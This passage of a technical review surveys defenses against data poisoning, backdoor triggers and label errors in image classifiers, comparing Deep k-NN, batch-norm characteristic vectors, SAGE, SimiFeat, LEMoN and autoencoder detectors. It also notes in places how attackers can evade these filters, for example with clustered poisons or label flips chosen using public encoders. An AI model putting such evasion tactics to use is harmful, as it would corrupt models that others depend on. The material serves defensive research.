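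None of these attackers designed their poisons to pass Deep k-NN's vote. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker can craft poisons that score low on whatever anomaly measure a filter uses. Aghakhani and colleagues note that an attacker could evade Deep k-NN simply by adding more poisons next to the existing ones, so that they vote for one another.

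### Characteristic vectors

In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) tested Deep k-NN against many more poisons and proposed a replacement. They argue that a successful poison must resemble the target class throughout the network, from the early layers that respond to edges and colors to the late ones that respond to whole objects. Their filter therefore uses all the layers instead of only the second-to-last.

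The method uses the network's batch normalization layers, which keep track of the mean and variance of each channel, meaning each learned feature. For every image, the defender records these two statistics for every channel at each such layer. The resulting list of numbers is the image's characteristic vector. The defender then computes the same statistics over all images with a given label, poisons included, which gives one centroid per class. The distance between image $x$ and the centroid of class $y$ is

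$$d(x, y) = \sum_i \gamma_i \bigl[\beta\, s(\mu_i(x), \mu_i(y)) + (1-\beta)\, s(\sigma_i^2(x), \sigma_i^2(y))\bigr]$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the means and variances at layer $i$, $s$ is cosine distance, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta$ are weights. If the nearest centroid belongs to a class other than the image's label, the defender deletes the image.

The experiment again used 500 fine-tuning images, with ships as the base class and frogs as the target class. Poisons made up 14% of the dataset, or about 70 images, which is more than the 50 genuine frogs. The table shows how often attacks that had succeeded without a defense still succeeded, averaged over four networks. Gradient matching makes the training gradients of the poisons point in the direction the attacker wants.

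| Attack | Success after Deep k-NN | Success after characteristic vectors | Test accuracy after Deep k-NN | Test accuracy after characteristic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% | 2.9% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.1% | 4.2% | 87.4% | 89.6% |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% | 4.0% | 87.4% | 89.6% |

A model trained only on clean data had an accuracy of 89.6%, so the new filter barely reduced accuracy. Deep k-NN did well at lower poison levels but failed quickly as the number of poisoned examples rose.

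A simplified case shows why centroids can withstand so many poisons. Suppose 50 genuine ships lie at 0 on a line, all genuine frogs lie at 1, and the attacker adds 70 poisons at 1 with the label "ship". A vote among a poison's neighbors can go 69 to 50 in favor of "ship", which would keep the poison. The centroid of everything labeled "ship" moves to 70/120, or about 0.58. A poison is 0.42 from that centroid and 0 from the frog centroid, so a centroid filter deletes it. A genuine ship is 0.58 from its own centroid and 1 from the frog centroid, so it stays. However, the filter also deletes some slightly unusual genuine frogs, such as one at 0.75, which is now closer to the ship centroid.

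De Gaspari and colleagues found that the poisons their filter misses are mostly harmless. These "failed poisons" have characteristic vectors like those of ordinary ships, and a network trained on them still classifies the target correctly. The filter can therefore protect a network well even when its detection rate is low.

The evidence for filtering on batch normalization statistics is narrower than for Deep k-NN in one respect, because it all comes from one pair of classes and 30 targets. The attacks also did not account for these statistics. An attacker who knew about the filter could add them to the attack objective, but would still have to bring the poisons close enough to the target to change the classifier.

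### Few poisons removed, few attacks left

In the newest retest, reported in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) put 500 poisons into the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images and set $k$ to the class size. The attacker could change each color value by at most 8, 16 or 22 steps out of 255. Each row of the table covers 20 poisoned datasets.

| Attack | Largest change | Success without filter | Success after Deep k-NN | Poisons removed (of 500) | Clean images removed |
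|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 15% | 0% | 34 | 187 |
| Feature collision | 22 | 35% | 10% | 115 | 188 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 100% | 20% | 65 | 187 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 95% | 10% | 219 | 187 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 75% | 10% | 19 | 186 |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 100% | 5% | 56 | 186 |

Deep k-NN removed 4% to 44% of the poisons here, against more than 99% in the original experiments. The limit on pixel changes explains at least part of the gap. For every attack, the filter caught more poisons when the attacker could make larger changes, which suggests that many poisons made under the tight limit stayed close to their own class. In the original experiments, Peri and colleagues also excluded all collections of poisons that failed to fool an undefended model.

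Most Bullseye attacks nevertheless failed after the filter had removed just 65 of 500 poisons. This may be because the poisons that moved furthest toward the target, which are the ones the vote detects, contribute most to the attack. This explanation fits what De Gaspari and colleagues observed about failed poisons, but Han and colleagues did not test it directly.

Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, requires a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisons. By default the defender has two of these and 20 verified clean images, two from each class. The score of a new image $x$ is

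$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j} g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of $x$ and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate. The defender deletes images with a score of 0.5 or more. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting and left an attack success of at most 5%, at the cost of some 270 to 510 clean images.

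The requirement for confirmed poisons is hard to meet. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons made by altering the input and keeping the label. A defender may get two confirmed poisons by investigating an incident, but is unlikely to find them by looking through the data.

Deep k-NN has been less reliable on data other than images. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) tests it on Android malware detectors whose training labels an attacker has spoofed. The filter helped a linear support vector machine and a neural network against an attack on overall accuracy, but not the other models. It also markedly lowered the share of malware that a random forest detected, even when the data contained no poisons.

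### Without a clean encoder

All of these successes depend on an encoder that places a poisoned ship among the frogs. An encoder trained on clean data does this because it was never trained to classify the altered image as a ship. If the defender trains the encoder on the poisoned set, training pushes it to group images by label, including the poisons. The better it fits the poisons' labels, the more likely the poisons are to have ships as neighbors and pass the vote.

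Peri and colleagues did not test such an encoder, and they limited their claim to attacks that produce the clustering their defense relies on. De Gaspari and colleagues' filter also needs a pretrained encoder, and they leave training from scratch to future work. They did test an encoder trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes but partly different images. With that encoder, attacks succeeded at most 4.4% of the time against their filter, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded 82% of the time against Deep k-NN. The encoder's training data can therefore differ somewhat from the data being filtered, but in this test it was still clean.

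Feature collision and the polytope attacks mostly fail anyway when the victim trains the whole network from scratch, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues note in *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced gradient matching. Aghakhani and colleagues report a benchmark in which these attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, compared with 26% for gradient matching. But on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%.

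Han and colleagues' gradient matching results come closest to testing Deep k-NN in this setting, since those victim models were trained from scratch. Attack success fell from 75–100% to 5–10%, but two details make the drop hard to interpret.

The filter removed about 186 clean images in the gradient matching runs, almost exactly as many as in the runs with a pretrained network. This suggests that both sets of runs used the same encoder for filtering, rather than one trained on the poisoned data.

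Accuracy also fell from about 95% to 90%, although the filter had deleted less than 0.5% of the images. Removing so few images cannot plausibly lower accuracy by five percentage points, so the defended and undefended models probably differed in some other part of their training. That difference may also have weakened the attack.

A defender who has no clean encoder can instead filter by gradients during training. Yang and colleagues report that their method reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 45% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%. When Han and colleagues tested the method, few attacks succeeded, but it discarded about 40% of the training set and kept more than 400 of the 500 poisons.

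## Wrong labels found with learned and pretrained image features

In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) built a filter around an encoder trained on the same data it was meant to clean, which Peri and colleagues had not tested. They used the filter to find wrong labels instead of altered images. Later papers kept the label vote but took the embeddings from networks trained without the suspect labels, so their results show how much the encoder matters.

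### A network trained on the wrong labels

The filter has the same name and voting rule as Peri and colleagues' Deep k-NN but uses different features. The defender first trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, including the wrong labels. An image's embedding is the output of this network's logit layer, a list with one score per class. The defender deletes every image whose label loses the nearest-neighbor vote, then trains a new network on the rest.

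Trusted data are optional. If the defender has some, they train one network on 70% of the trusted examples and another on the same 70% plus the suspect data, then compare the two on the remaining 30%. If adding the suspect data helped, the defender trains the preliminary network on all the trusted and suspect data, and otherwise on the trusted examples alone. The defender also uses the trusted examples as voting neighbors and includes them in the final training set.

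Bahri and colleagues corrupted labels in three ways. Uniform noise replaces a label with a random class, possibly the same one, and flip noise replaces it with a random different class. Hard flips change half of the selected labels to one fixed wrong class per original class, to imitate confusion between similar classes. They tested 11 noise rates from 0 to 100% and summarized the results by the area under the error curve. Some of these areas exceed 10, so they are apparently sums of the 11 test errors. The average errors below are the areas divided by 11, for uniform noise with 5% of the data trusted.

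| Dataset | No filter | Trusted examples only | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.0% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.1% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.0% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.3% | 63.6% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.5% | 92.9% | 87.0% |

The averages are high because they include noise rates at which most labels are random. Filtering beat training on the trusted examples alone on all five datasets, unlike in the Spambase and MNIST experiments with outlier scores, where the defender could have discarded the untrusted data and lost nothing.

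On CIFAR-100, the filter did slightly worse than no filter. Without trusted data, it was only average there, though it matched or beat the other methods on MNIST. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* suggests that neighbors are less informative on CIFAR-100 because its 100 logits, one per class, make a high-dimensional space. The choice of $k$ may also have contributed. Bahri and colleagues used $k=500$ on all the image datasets, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so some of an image's 500 neighbors must come from other classes. They found that a wide range of $k$ gave similar results, but their noise was mostly random, and a larger vote averages out random noise.

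Hard flips were more difficult, and on CIFAR-10 the filter handled them worse than competing methods did. This is because wrong labels outvote the true class more often when they are all for the same class. Suppose an encoder is perfect, so all ten neighbors of an image belong to its true class, and 30% of the labels are wrong. The true class wins the vote more than 99% of the time if the wrong labels are spread over nine other classes, but only 90% of the time if they are all for the same one.

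### When the vote is right

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, state the condition on which the vote depends. A dataset satisfies it to degree $1-\delta_k$ if an example and all of its $k$ nearest neighbors belong to the same true class with at least that probability. For two classes, with at most a share $e$ of the labels wrong in any region, they prove that

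$$P(\text{vote correct}) \ge (1-\delta_k) \sum_{l=0}^{k'} \binom{k+1}{l} e^l (1-e)^{k+1-l}, \qquad k' = \left\lceil \frac{k+1}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

The first factor measures the encoder, and the second is the probability that wrong labels are a minority among the $k+1$ labels, including the example's own.

A two-class case with $k=10$ and 20% of labels flipped at random shows the effect of a weaker encoder. With a good encoder, each neighbor has a 95% chance of belonging to the example's true class. A neighbor votes correctly if it belongs to that class and its label is intact, or if it belongs to the other class and its label is flipped, so the chance of a correct vote is $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$. With a weaker encoder, where a neighbor has only a 70% chance of belonging to the true class, it is 0.62. The table assumes that neighbors vote independently and that ties are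 broken at random.

| | 95% agreement | 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbor votes for the true class | 77% | 62% |
| The true class wins the vote | 96.5% | 77.4% |
| Wrong labels caught, of 200 | 193 | 155 |
| Correct labels flagged, of 800 | 28 | 181 |

With the weaker encoder, the method catches a fifth fewer wrong labels and produces more than six times as many false positives. Most of the images it flags have correct labels.

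The formal condition is much stricter than the vote requires. At 95% agreement, all ten neighbors belong to the right class only 60% of the time, and at 70% agreement only 3% of the time. The guarantee is nearly useless at 70% agreement, although the vote is still right three-quarters of the time.

The bound explains why $k$ should not be too large. A vote among more neighbors is better at overcoming random label errors, but the added neighbors lie farther away and are less likely to share the example's class. With 40% of the labels wrong, going from 5 neighbors to 20 raises the bound's second factor from 0.54 to 0.83. If the condition holds for 80% of images at $k=5$, the larger vote improves the bound only if the condition still holds for at least 53% at $k=20$. Zhu and colleagues settled on $k=10$. Bahri and colleagues could use $k=500$, probably because training on labels gathers each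 class into one region more neatly than a general-purpose encoder does.

### The same vote on different features

SimiFeat, the filter by Zhu and colleagues, repeats the vote 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and flags an image if its label loses in more than half of the repetitions. Zhu and colleagues also ran this vote on the logits of a network trained on the wrong labels, to imitate the method of Bahri and colleagues.

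The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the filter flags). The self-supervised encoder is a ResNet-34 trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels and trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image. "Human" errors come from crowd workers. "Paired" errors change 30% of the labels, always replacing a given class with the same wrong class. The first row is a baseline calculated from the error rates.

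| Features | CIFAR-10, human (16% wrong) | CIFAR-10, paired | CIFAR-100, human (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: flag every image | 28 | 46 | 57 | 46 |
| Logits after training on the wrong labels | 56.2 | 75.2 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Self-supervised embeddings | 82.3 | 82.5 | 73.2 | 65.4 |
| CLIP, then a linear layer trained on the wrong labels | 83.0 | 77.0 | 72.3 | 65.0 |
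| CLIP embeddings | 87.4 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 73.5 |

On CIFAR-100 with human errors, using the logits of the network trained on the wrong labels worked no better than flagging every image. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to memorization. The network learns to group images by their given labels, right or wrong, as an encoder trained on clean-label poisons does. Adding one linear layer trained on the wrong labels also made CLIP's features worse in all four columns.

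The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bahri and colleagues, because Zhu and colleagues had to rebuild the method without its original code and their vote uses 10 neighbors instead of 500. But the comparison isolates the effect of the features, and the differences are large.

### Which encoder

Zhu and colleagues then compared eight encoders. They used a second version of SimiFeat that ranks each class's images by how well their labels match their neighbors' labels, estimates how many labels are wrong, and flags that many images. The table covers human labeling errors and gives the share of images whose neighbors all belong to the image's true class.

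| Encoder's training data | CIFAR-10: all neighbors agree | CIFAR-10: F1 | CIFAR-100: all neighbors agree | CIFAR-100: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels, ResNet-18 | 35.7% | 75.4 | 11.3% | 74.9 |
| ImageNet with labels, ResNet-34 | 48.1% | 79.5 | 16.2% | 76.9 |
| ImageNet with labels, ResNet-50 | 45.8% | 78.4 | 15.8% | 76.6 |
| Captioned web images (CLIP) | 64.1% | 87.5 | 19.9% | 79.2 |
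| CIFAR-10 without labels | 69.3% | 83.3 | 2.6% | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 without labels | 18.6% | 60.0 | 22.5% | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with correct labels | 99.4% | 98.4 | 0.2% | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 with correct labels | 18.6% | 60.2 | 89.1% | 92.9 |

The near-perfect scores in the last two rows come from encoders trained on the correct labels of the images being tested, and no defender has those labels. Such encoders perform poorly on other datasets. The one trained on CIFAR-10 labels scored 60.9 on CIFAR-100, barely above the 57 that comes from flagging every image, probably because it had learned to ignore features that don't help separate its ten classes.

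Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised features transfer better than supervised ones. Their results support this for transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (68.0 for self-supervised features, 60.9 for supervised) but not from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (60.0 and 60.2). CLIP had the best score of any realistic encoder on both datasets.

Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024) compared a different set of encoders in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*. They used the neighbors to classify new images instead of looking for wrong labels, and their training labels were correct. Their method uses from 11 to 51 neighbors, depending on the image, and gives more weight to those with reliable labels.

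| Encoder | Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, base | Fill in hidden parts of images | 72.0% | 45.2% |
| MAE, large | Same | 83.0% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 84.1% | 60.3% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet labels | 87.3% | 64.6% |
| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet labels | 94.6% | 77.6% |
| CLIP, base | Captioned web images | 92.2% | 69.0% |
| CLIP, large | Captioned web images | 95.7% | 75.7% |
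| DINOv2, base | 142 million images, no labels | 98.7% | 89.4% |
| DINOv2, large | Same | 99.4% | 91.7% |

MAE and DINOv2 are both self-supervised but are at opposite ends of the table, so whether an encoder was trained without labels is a poor guide to how well it performs. Architecture matters too. A large vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels was 13 points better on CIFAR-100 than a ResNet-101 trained with the same labels, and slightly better than the large CLIP model.

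The table also gives a rough estimate of false positives. If the neighbors misclassify 8.3% of new images even when all labels are correct, a similar vote on a clean training set would flag about the same share. On CIFAR-100, that share is 31% for the base CLIP model.

### Fine-grained classes and medical images

Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, compared label-error detectors on eight datasets. 

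The AUROC of a graded label vote fell from 0.978 on CIFAR-10 to 0.874 on CIFAR-100, 0.832 on miniImageNet and 0.715 on Stanford Cars.

Stanford Cars labels each image with the car's model and year. Two model years of one car may differ only in a grille or a lamp, while photographs of the same car differ in color, angle and background. If these larger differences dominate the distance, an image's neighbors are similar photographs rather than cars of the same model. The label errors also came from the web, while CIFAR's came from crowd workers, so fine classes may not explain the whole drop. Even the best detector that trained a classifier on the dataset reached only 0.722.

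LEMoN itself adds captions to the comparison. For an image $x$ with caption or class name $y$, the outlier score is

$$s = d(x,y) + \beta s_n + \gamma s_m$$

The first term is the distance between the CLIP embeddings of image and text. The term $s_n$ is the average distance from $y$ to the captions of the images nearest to $x$, and $s_m$ is the average distance from $x$ to the images of the captions nearest to $y$. Neighbors count for less if they are far away or if their own image and caption fit each other badly. If $\beta$ is very large, $\gamma$ is zero, neighbors are unweighted and the captions are class labels, the score reduces to the graded vote.

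The text helped most on miniImageNet, where the AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.900. On Stanford Cars it rose only to 0.731. Zhang and colleagues tuned these versions on examples with known errors, but using fixed settings instead lowered the AUROC by only 0.016 on average.

Medical images are similarly difficult because general training does little to teach an encoder the differences that decide a diagnosis. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven classes, Di Salvo and colleagues' neighbor method classified 73.1% of images correctly with DINOv2 embeddings and correct labels, while a linear classifier on the same embeddings reached 78.8%. The embeddings therefore contain useful information that plain distance, which weights every direction equally, does not fully capture.

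Wrong labels can be much easier to detect with an encoder trained on the right domain. Zhang and colleagues gave 40% of the chest X-rays in a collection of about 377,000 the report of another X-ray with the same disease label, then ran LEMoN with three encoders. The AUROC was 0.704 with BiomedCLIP, which had trained on general biomedical images and text, and 0.885 with CheXzero, which had trained on the correct X-ray reports. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the corrupted X-ray data reached 0.772, so the right domain mattered more than clean training data. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a million clothing photographs, where one round of training on the noisy labels before filtering raised the final classifier's accuracy from 72.4% to 73.6%.

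A defender can test an encoder before relying on it. For each medical image, *CANDOR* (2026) compares the nearest neighbors that share its finding with the nearest ones that don't. It makes this comparison within groups of images acquired the same way, because two scans from one machine may have similar embeddings for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) applies a method based on SimiFeat to labeled objects within images and reports that the results are sensitive to the encoder and the distance measure.

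### Mistakes and chosen flips

Nearly all of these scores concern random or human errors, which can be very common. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) collected 496,377 judgments from 933 medical crowd workers on a public dermatology dataset and found label errors in 32% of it. An attacker may need far fewer wrong labels. If an attacker flipped 500 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 labels and the vote caught all of them, the defender would also flag about 4,100 clean images with the large DINOv2 model and 15,400 with the base CLIP model, at the error rates in Di Salvo and colleagues' comparison. Poisons would make up 11% of the flagged images with DINOv2 and 3% with CLIP.

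A frozen encoder keeps its advantage under attack, because flipping labels cannot change its embeddings. In Bahri and colleagues' filter, by contrast, the attacker's labels help train the encoder and also count in the vote. The CLIP model trained on corrupted X-ray data succeeded despite random swaps, which teach an encoder no consistent wrong association. An attacker could choose swaps that do, so this success is less reassuring against attacks.

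These detection rates do not hold when an attacker chooses which labels to flip, because he can download the same public encoder and pick images whose neighbors already belong to the target class. The dog-to-cat backdoor survived a vote on pretrained embeddings even though the vote had a high AUROC. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites earlier work in which chosen flips damaged even classifiers trained to tolerate wrong labels, and *BadLabel* (2023) extends such attacks from linear two-class models to deep networks with many classes.

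Bahri and colleagues' theory does allow for any pattern of wrong labels, but its guarantee depends on how far apart they are. If $S$ is the smallest distance between two mislabeled points, $n$ the number of clean examples and $D$ the dimension, the guarantee requires

$$k \le K S^D n$$

for some constant $K$, along with a minimum value of $k$. Halving the spacing in ten dimensions lowers the largest permitted $k$ by a factor of 1,024. In their two-dimensional simulation with 100 mislabeled points on a grid, the vote's accuracy fell as the grid shrank, and the defender needed more clean examples to compensate.

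Weighting the votes does not remove this weakness. Di Salvo and colleagues give each training image a weight of $1/k$, where $k$ is the smallest number of neighbors from 11 to 51 whose vote matches the image's label, or 1/51 if none does. They found that paired errors can form clusters in the embedding space. With 50 images per class and 30% paired errors, the weights raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.0%. But if an attacker flips the labels of most images in a tight cluster, the weights favor the flipped images. These match the vote of their 11 nearest neighbors and get the highest weight, 1/11, while a clean image among them can get as little as 1/51.

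## Autoencoder reconstruction error

The distance scores and the label vote compare an example with individual neighbors. An autoencoder compares it with a summary of the whole training set, which the network stores in its weights. It compresses each input $x$ into a short code and rebuilds it as $x'$, and training minimizes the average squared error over $n$ inputs of $d$ pixels:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert x_i - x_i'\rVert^2$$

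The code is too small to hold every detail, so the network keeps what most inputs have in common, such as the strokes of handwritten digits, and reconstructs unusual inputs poorly. With only linear layers, the method is essentially the same as the singular-value filter from the Enron experiments.

### What the average hides

Flipping a label doesn't change an ordinary autoencoder's error. A faint change to the image adds very little, because the error grows with the square of the change. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1, clean images have an average squared error of 0.01, and the autoencoder reproduces none of the attacker's change. Altering every pixel by 8/255 then adds about 0.001 to the error, 16/255 adds about 0.004, and 32/255 adds about 0.016. The increase from the 8/255 change is easy to lose in the ordinary variation between clean images, unlike the increase from the 32/255 change.

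*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports such a sudden drop for MagNet, an autoencoder-based detector of images altered to fool an already trained model. MagNet caught 100% of the images made by one attack at strength 32 but only 3% at strength 16. Clean-label poisons often change images by no more than the lower strength, so a detector that uses averaged reconstruction error would probably miss many of them too.

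A trigger patch makes large changes to a small number of pixels. A 3 by 3 patch covers 9 of the 784 pixels in a digit image. If the autoencoder's squared error is 0.25 on those nine pixels and 0.01 elsewhere, the average over the image is 0.0128, compared with 0.01 without the patch. Averaging divides the patch's extra error per pixel by about 87 (784/9), and a clean digit with slightly odd handwriting can easily have a higher average error.

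The defender can instead average the error within every 3 by 3 window and take the largest result. The window that covers the patch exactly has an error of 0.25, so the patch's error is not diluted. But the image has 676 such windows, and the largest error among them can be high even in a clean image. If a clean window exceeds the threshold once in 1,000 cases and the windows are independent, the defender flags about half of all clean images. A false positive rate of 1% would require a threshold that a clean window exceeds only once in about 67,000 cases. Real windows overlap, which makes the problem milder, but the maximum over many windows always needs a higher threshold than a single window would for the same false positive rate.

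### Adding the label to the score

Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, made reconstruction error sensitive to labels. Their network, the Classification Auto-Encoder (CAE), has a small classifier attached to the code. Training minimizes the reconstruction error and the classifier's loss together, so the code must contain enough information both to rebuild the image and to predict its label. The outlier score combines the two:

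$$\text{Error}(x) = \alpha\, RE(x) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x)$$

Here $RE$ is the normalized reconstruction error, $L$ is the classifier's loss on the given label, and $\alpha$ is 0.66. Suppose a clean image has $RE=0.1$ and $L=0.05$, which gives a score of 0.083. Flipping its label might raise $L$ to 0.9 and the score to 0.372. An altered image with a plausible label might have $RE=0.6$ and $L=0.05$, for a score of 0.413. Reconstruction error alone would catch only the altered image.

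The encoder for digits has two layers of small filters with a pooling step between them, and it mildly compresses 784 pixels to 588 numbers. The classifier has one layer of 128 units. To choose a cutoff, Razmi and Xiong fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores and delete the images in the higher-scoring group, so the defender does not have to guess how many images are poisoned.

When the training data is contaminated, the classifier should stop training early, before it memorizes the wrong labels, but image reconstruction takes longer to learn than classification. Razmi and Xiong therefore stop the CAE after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and train a separate, ordinary autoencoder for 300. Their combined method, CAE+, takes $RE$ from the ordinary autoencoder and $L$ from the CAE.

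The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target was a support vector machine trained on batches of 100 images, and the attacker usually added up to 10 poisoned images to each batch. These were label flips, optimized images with flipped labels, optimized images with their original labels, or an equal mixture of the three. The defender trained the detector on 50 contaminated batches and used it to clean 10 others.

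With 10% poison, the optimized images with flipped labels lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 60%. On the digits 4 and 0, CAE+ restored accuracy to nearly the clean level of 99% under all four attacks. CAE+ also outperformed the baselines on the tasks of sandals versus sneakers and airplanes versus automobiles, where Razmi and Xiong raised the share of poison to 30%.

One baseline deleted images far from the center of their class, which helped the classifier somewhat but also removed many clean images. The other baseline, MagNet, was trained on the same contaminated data. It failed against label flips, as expected, and came close to CAE+ only when the attacker had changed the images substantially. MagNet did much better when the defender also replaced each remaining image with its reconstruction before training the classifier, which may have erased some of the attacker's changes.

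CAE+ combines an ordinary autoencoder with a CAE, and each detects poisons that the other misses. When 10% of the detector's own training data was poisoned, the ordinary autoencoder missed label flips, while the CAE alone missed optimized images that kept their original labels. CAE+ had the best average. It still missed many of the optimized images, but most of those differed little from the genuine images they started as and did little harm.

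The comparison leaves out the label vote, which is the natural baseline for defending against flipped labels and needs no neural network. Razmi and Xiong also chose $\alpha$ by looking at how well different values worked against the same four attacks, which a defender facing an unknown attack cannot do. The automatic cutoff can also delete genuine images, because fitting a mixture of two groups usually produces a higher-scoring group even in clean data. Razmi and Xiong left backdoors for future work.

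### Searching for the worst region

*AutoDetect* looks for trigger patches in training images for object detection, where a model must both locate and name the objects in a picture. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, work at the Dutch research organization TNO and had military vehicles in mind. Their method uses the local maximum in place of the average:

1. Train an autoencoder on photographs from MS COCO, a large public collection, which the defender assumes to be clean.
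2. Compute the error at each pixel for a smaller clean set from the defender's own domain. Average it within every 25 by 25 window, which they call a slice, and fit a normal distribution to these slice errors.
3. For each new image, find the largest slice error and flag the image if that error lies above a chosen percentile of the distribution, such as the 95th.

The researchers pasted a colorful, slightly transparent patch of 25 by 25 pixels at a random place in copies of 320 by 320 pixel images. The patch covers 0.6% of the image, so averaging the error over the whole image would dilute the patch's error by a factor of 164. The table gives the AUROC for telling the copies from the originals. MilCivVeh is the researchers' own set of 1,456 pictures of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, and VOC2007 contains everyday photographs.

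| Method | MS COCO | VOC2007 | MilCivVeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| TRACE (requires the trained object detector) | 0.924 | 0.939 | – |
| PAD (looks for patches without any clean data) | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM (fits a Gaussian to embeddings at each position) | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

Three other methods from industrial inspection were no better than chance on MS COCO. One of them, PatchCore, scores each region of an image by its distance to the nearest stored embedding of a clean region. Liezenga and colleagues think the stored set was too small to represent such varied scenes. Memory limits restricted them to 5% of the training images, and PatchCore keeps only 1% of their embeddings, so it stored 0.05% of the available regions. PatchCore's result is therefore weak evidence against scoring regions by nearest-neighbor distance in general.

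The size of the slice matters a great deal. This selection of AUROCs is for the same patch at different sizes on MS COCO:

| Slice width | 10-pixel patch | 15-pixel patch | 20-pixel patch | 25-pixel patch | 40-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.803 | 0.860 |
| 15 pixels | 0.508 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.853 | 0.927 |
| 25 pixels | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.951 |
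| 40 pixels | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.755 | 0.986 |

Dilution explains the low values where the slice is wider than the patch. A 15-pixel patch fills 36% of a 25-pixel slice, and AutoDetect barely detects it. A 10-pixel patch is hard to find even with 10-pixel slices, which don't dilute it. Small slices are noisier, so the worst slice of a clean image often has as high a reconstruction error as the patch. The headline figure of 0.965 comes from a slice that matches the patch exactly, and a real defender could find that size only by luck or by trying several. Detection also depends on the patch's appearance, with a checkerboard the easiest to detect and a picture of a banana with a white border the hardest.

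When Liezenga and colleagues poisoned 30% of the vehicle images and trained a YOLOv10 object detector, the 10-pixel patch had the highest attack success rate, 39.4%, while the larger patches reached 17–24%. These results don't support their suggestion that very small patches may not matter because they may be too small to poison a model. The rates are hard to interpret, though, because the attack also changes the labels in the poisoned images, and the trained models often misclassified clean images in the same way. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors. They did not retrain a model after filtering, so the effect of AutoDetect on an attack's success is unknown.

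AutoDetect's threshold is also hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy. The threshold is the 95th percentile of errors on clean slices, so about 5% of clean slices should exceed it. Since each image has 87,616 overlapping slices, most clean images should have at least one above the threshold. Yet AutoDetect reached 95% accuracy on VOC2007, where half of the images were clean, so it can have flagged at most 10% of the clean images. Either the large errors are concentrated in a few images, or the actual procedure differs from the description. This does not affect the AUROCs, which depend only on how the images rank by their largest error. Setting the threshold from the largest slice error in each clean image would be safer.

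The method needs little clean data. Training the autoencoder on images from the target domain gave no improvement over training it on MS COCO, so the defender can reuse one network. For the vehicles, 99 clean images were enough to fit the distribution. A person can check that many by hand in about an hour, but a threshold based on so few images is imprecise.

### When the autoencoder learns the poisons

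A defender without clean images has to train the autoencoder on the suspect data, and the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct the poisons. If 10% of the images are poisons and each has nine times the error of a clean image, the poisons account for half of the total error. Halving the error on the poisons would then reduce the total as much as halving the error on all the clean images.

CAE+ worked with 10% poison in its training data, but those poisons may have been unusually hard to learn because the attacker made new ones for each batch, each with its own alterations. In a typical patch backdoor, all poisons contain the same pattern, and a network needs little capacity to learn a pattern it sees thousands of times. The success of CAE+ is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder trained on backdoored images would flag them.

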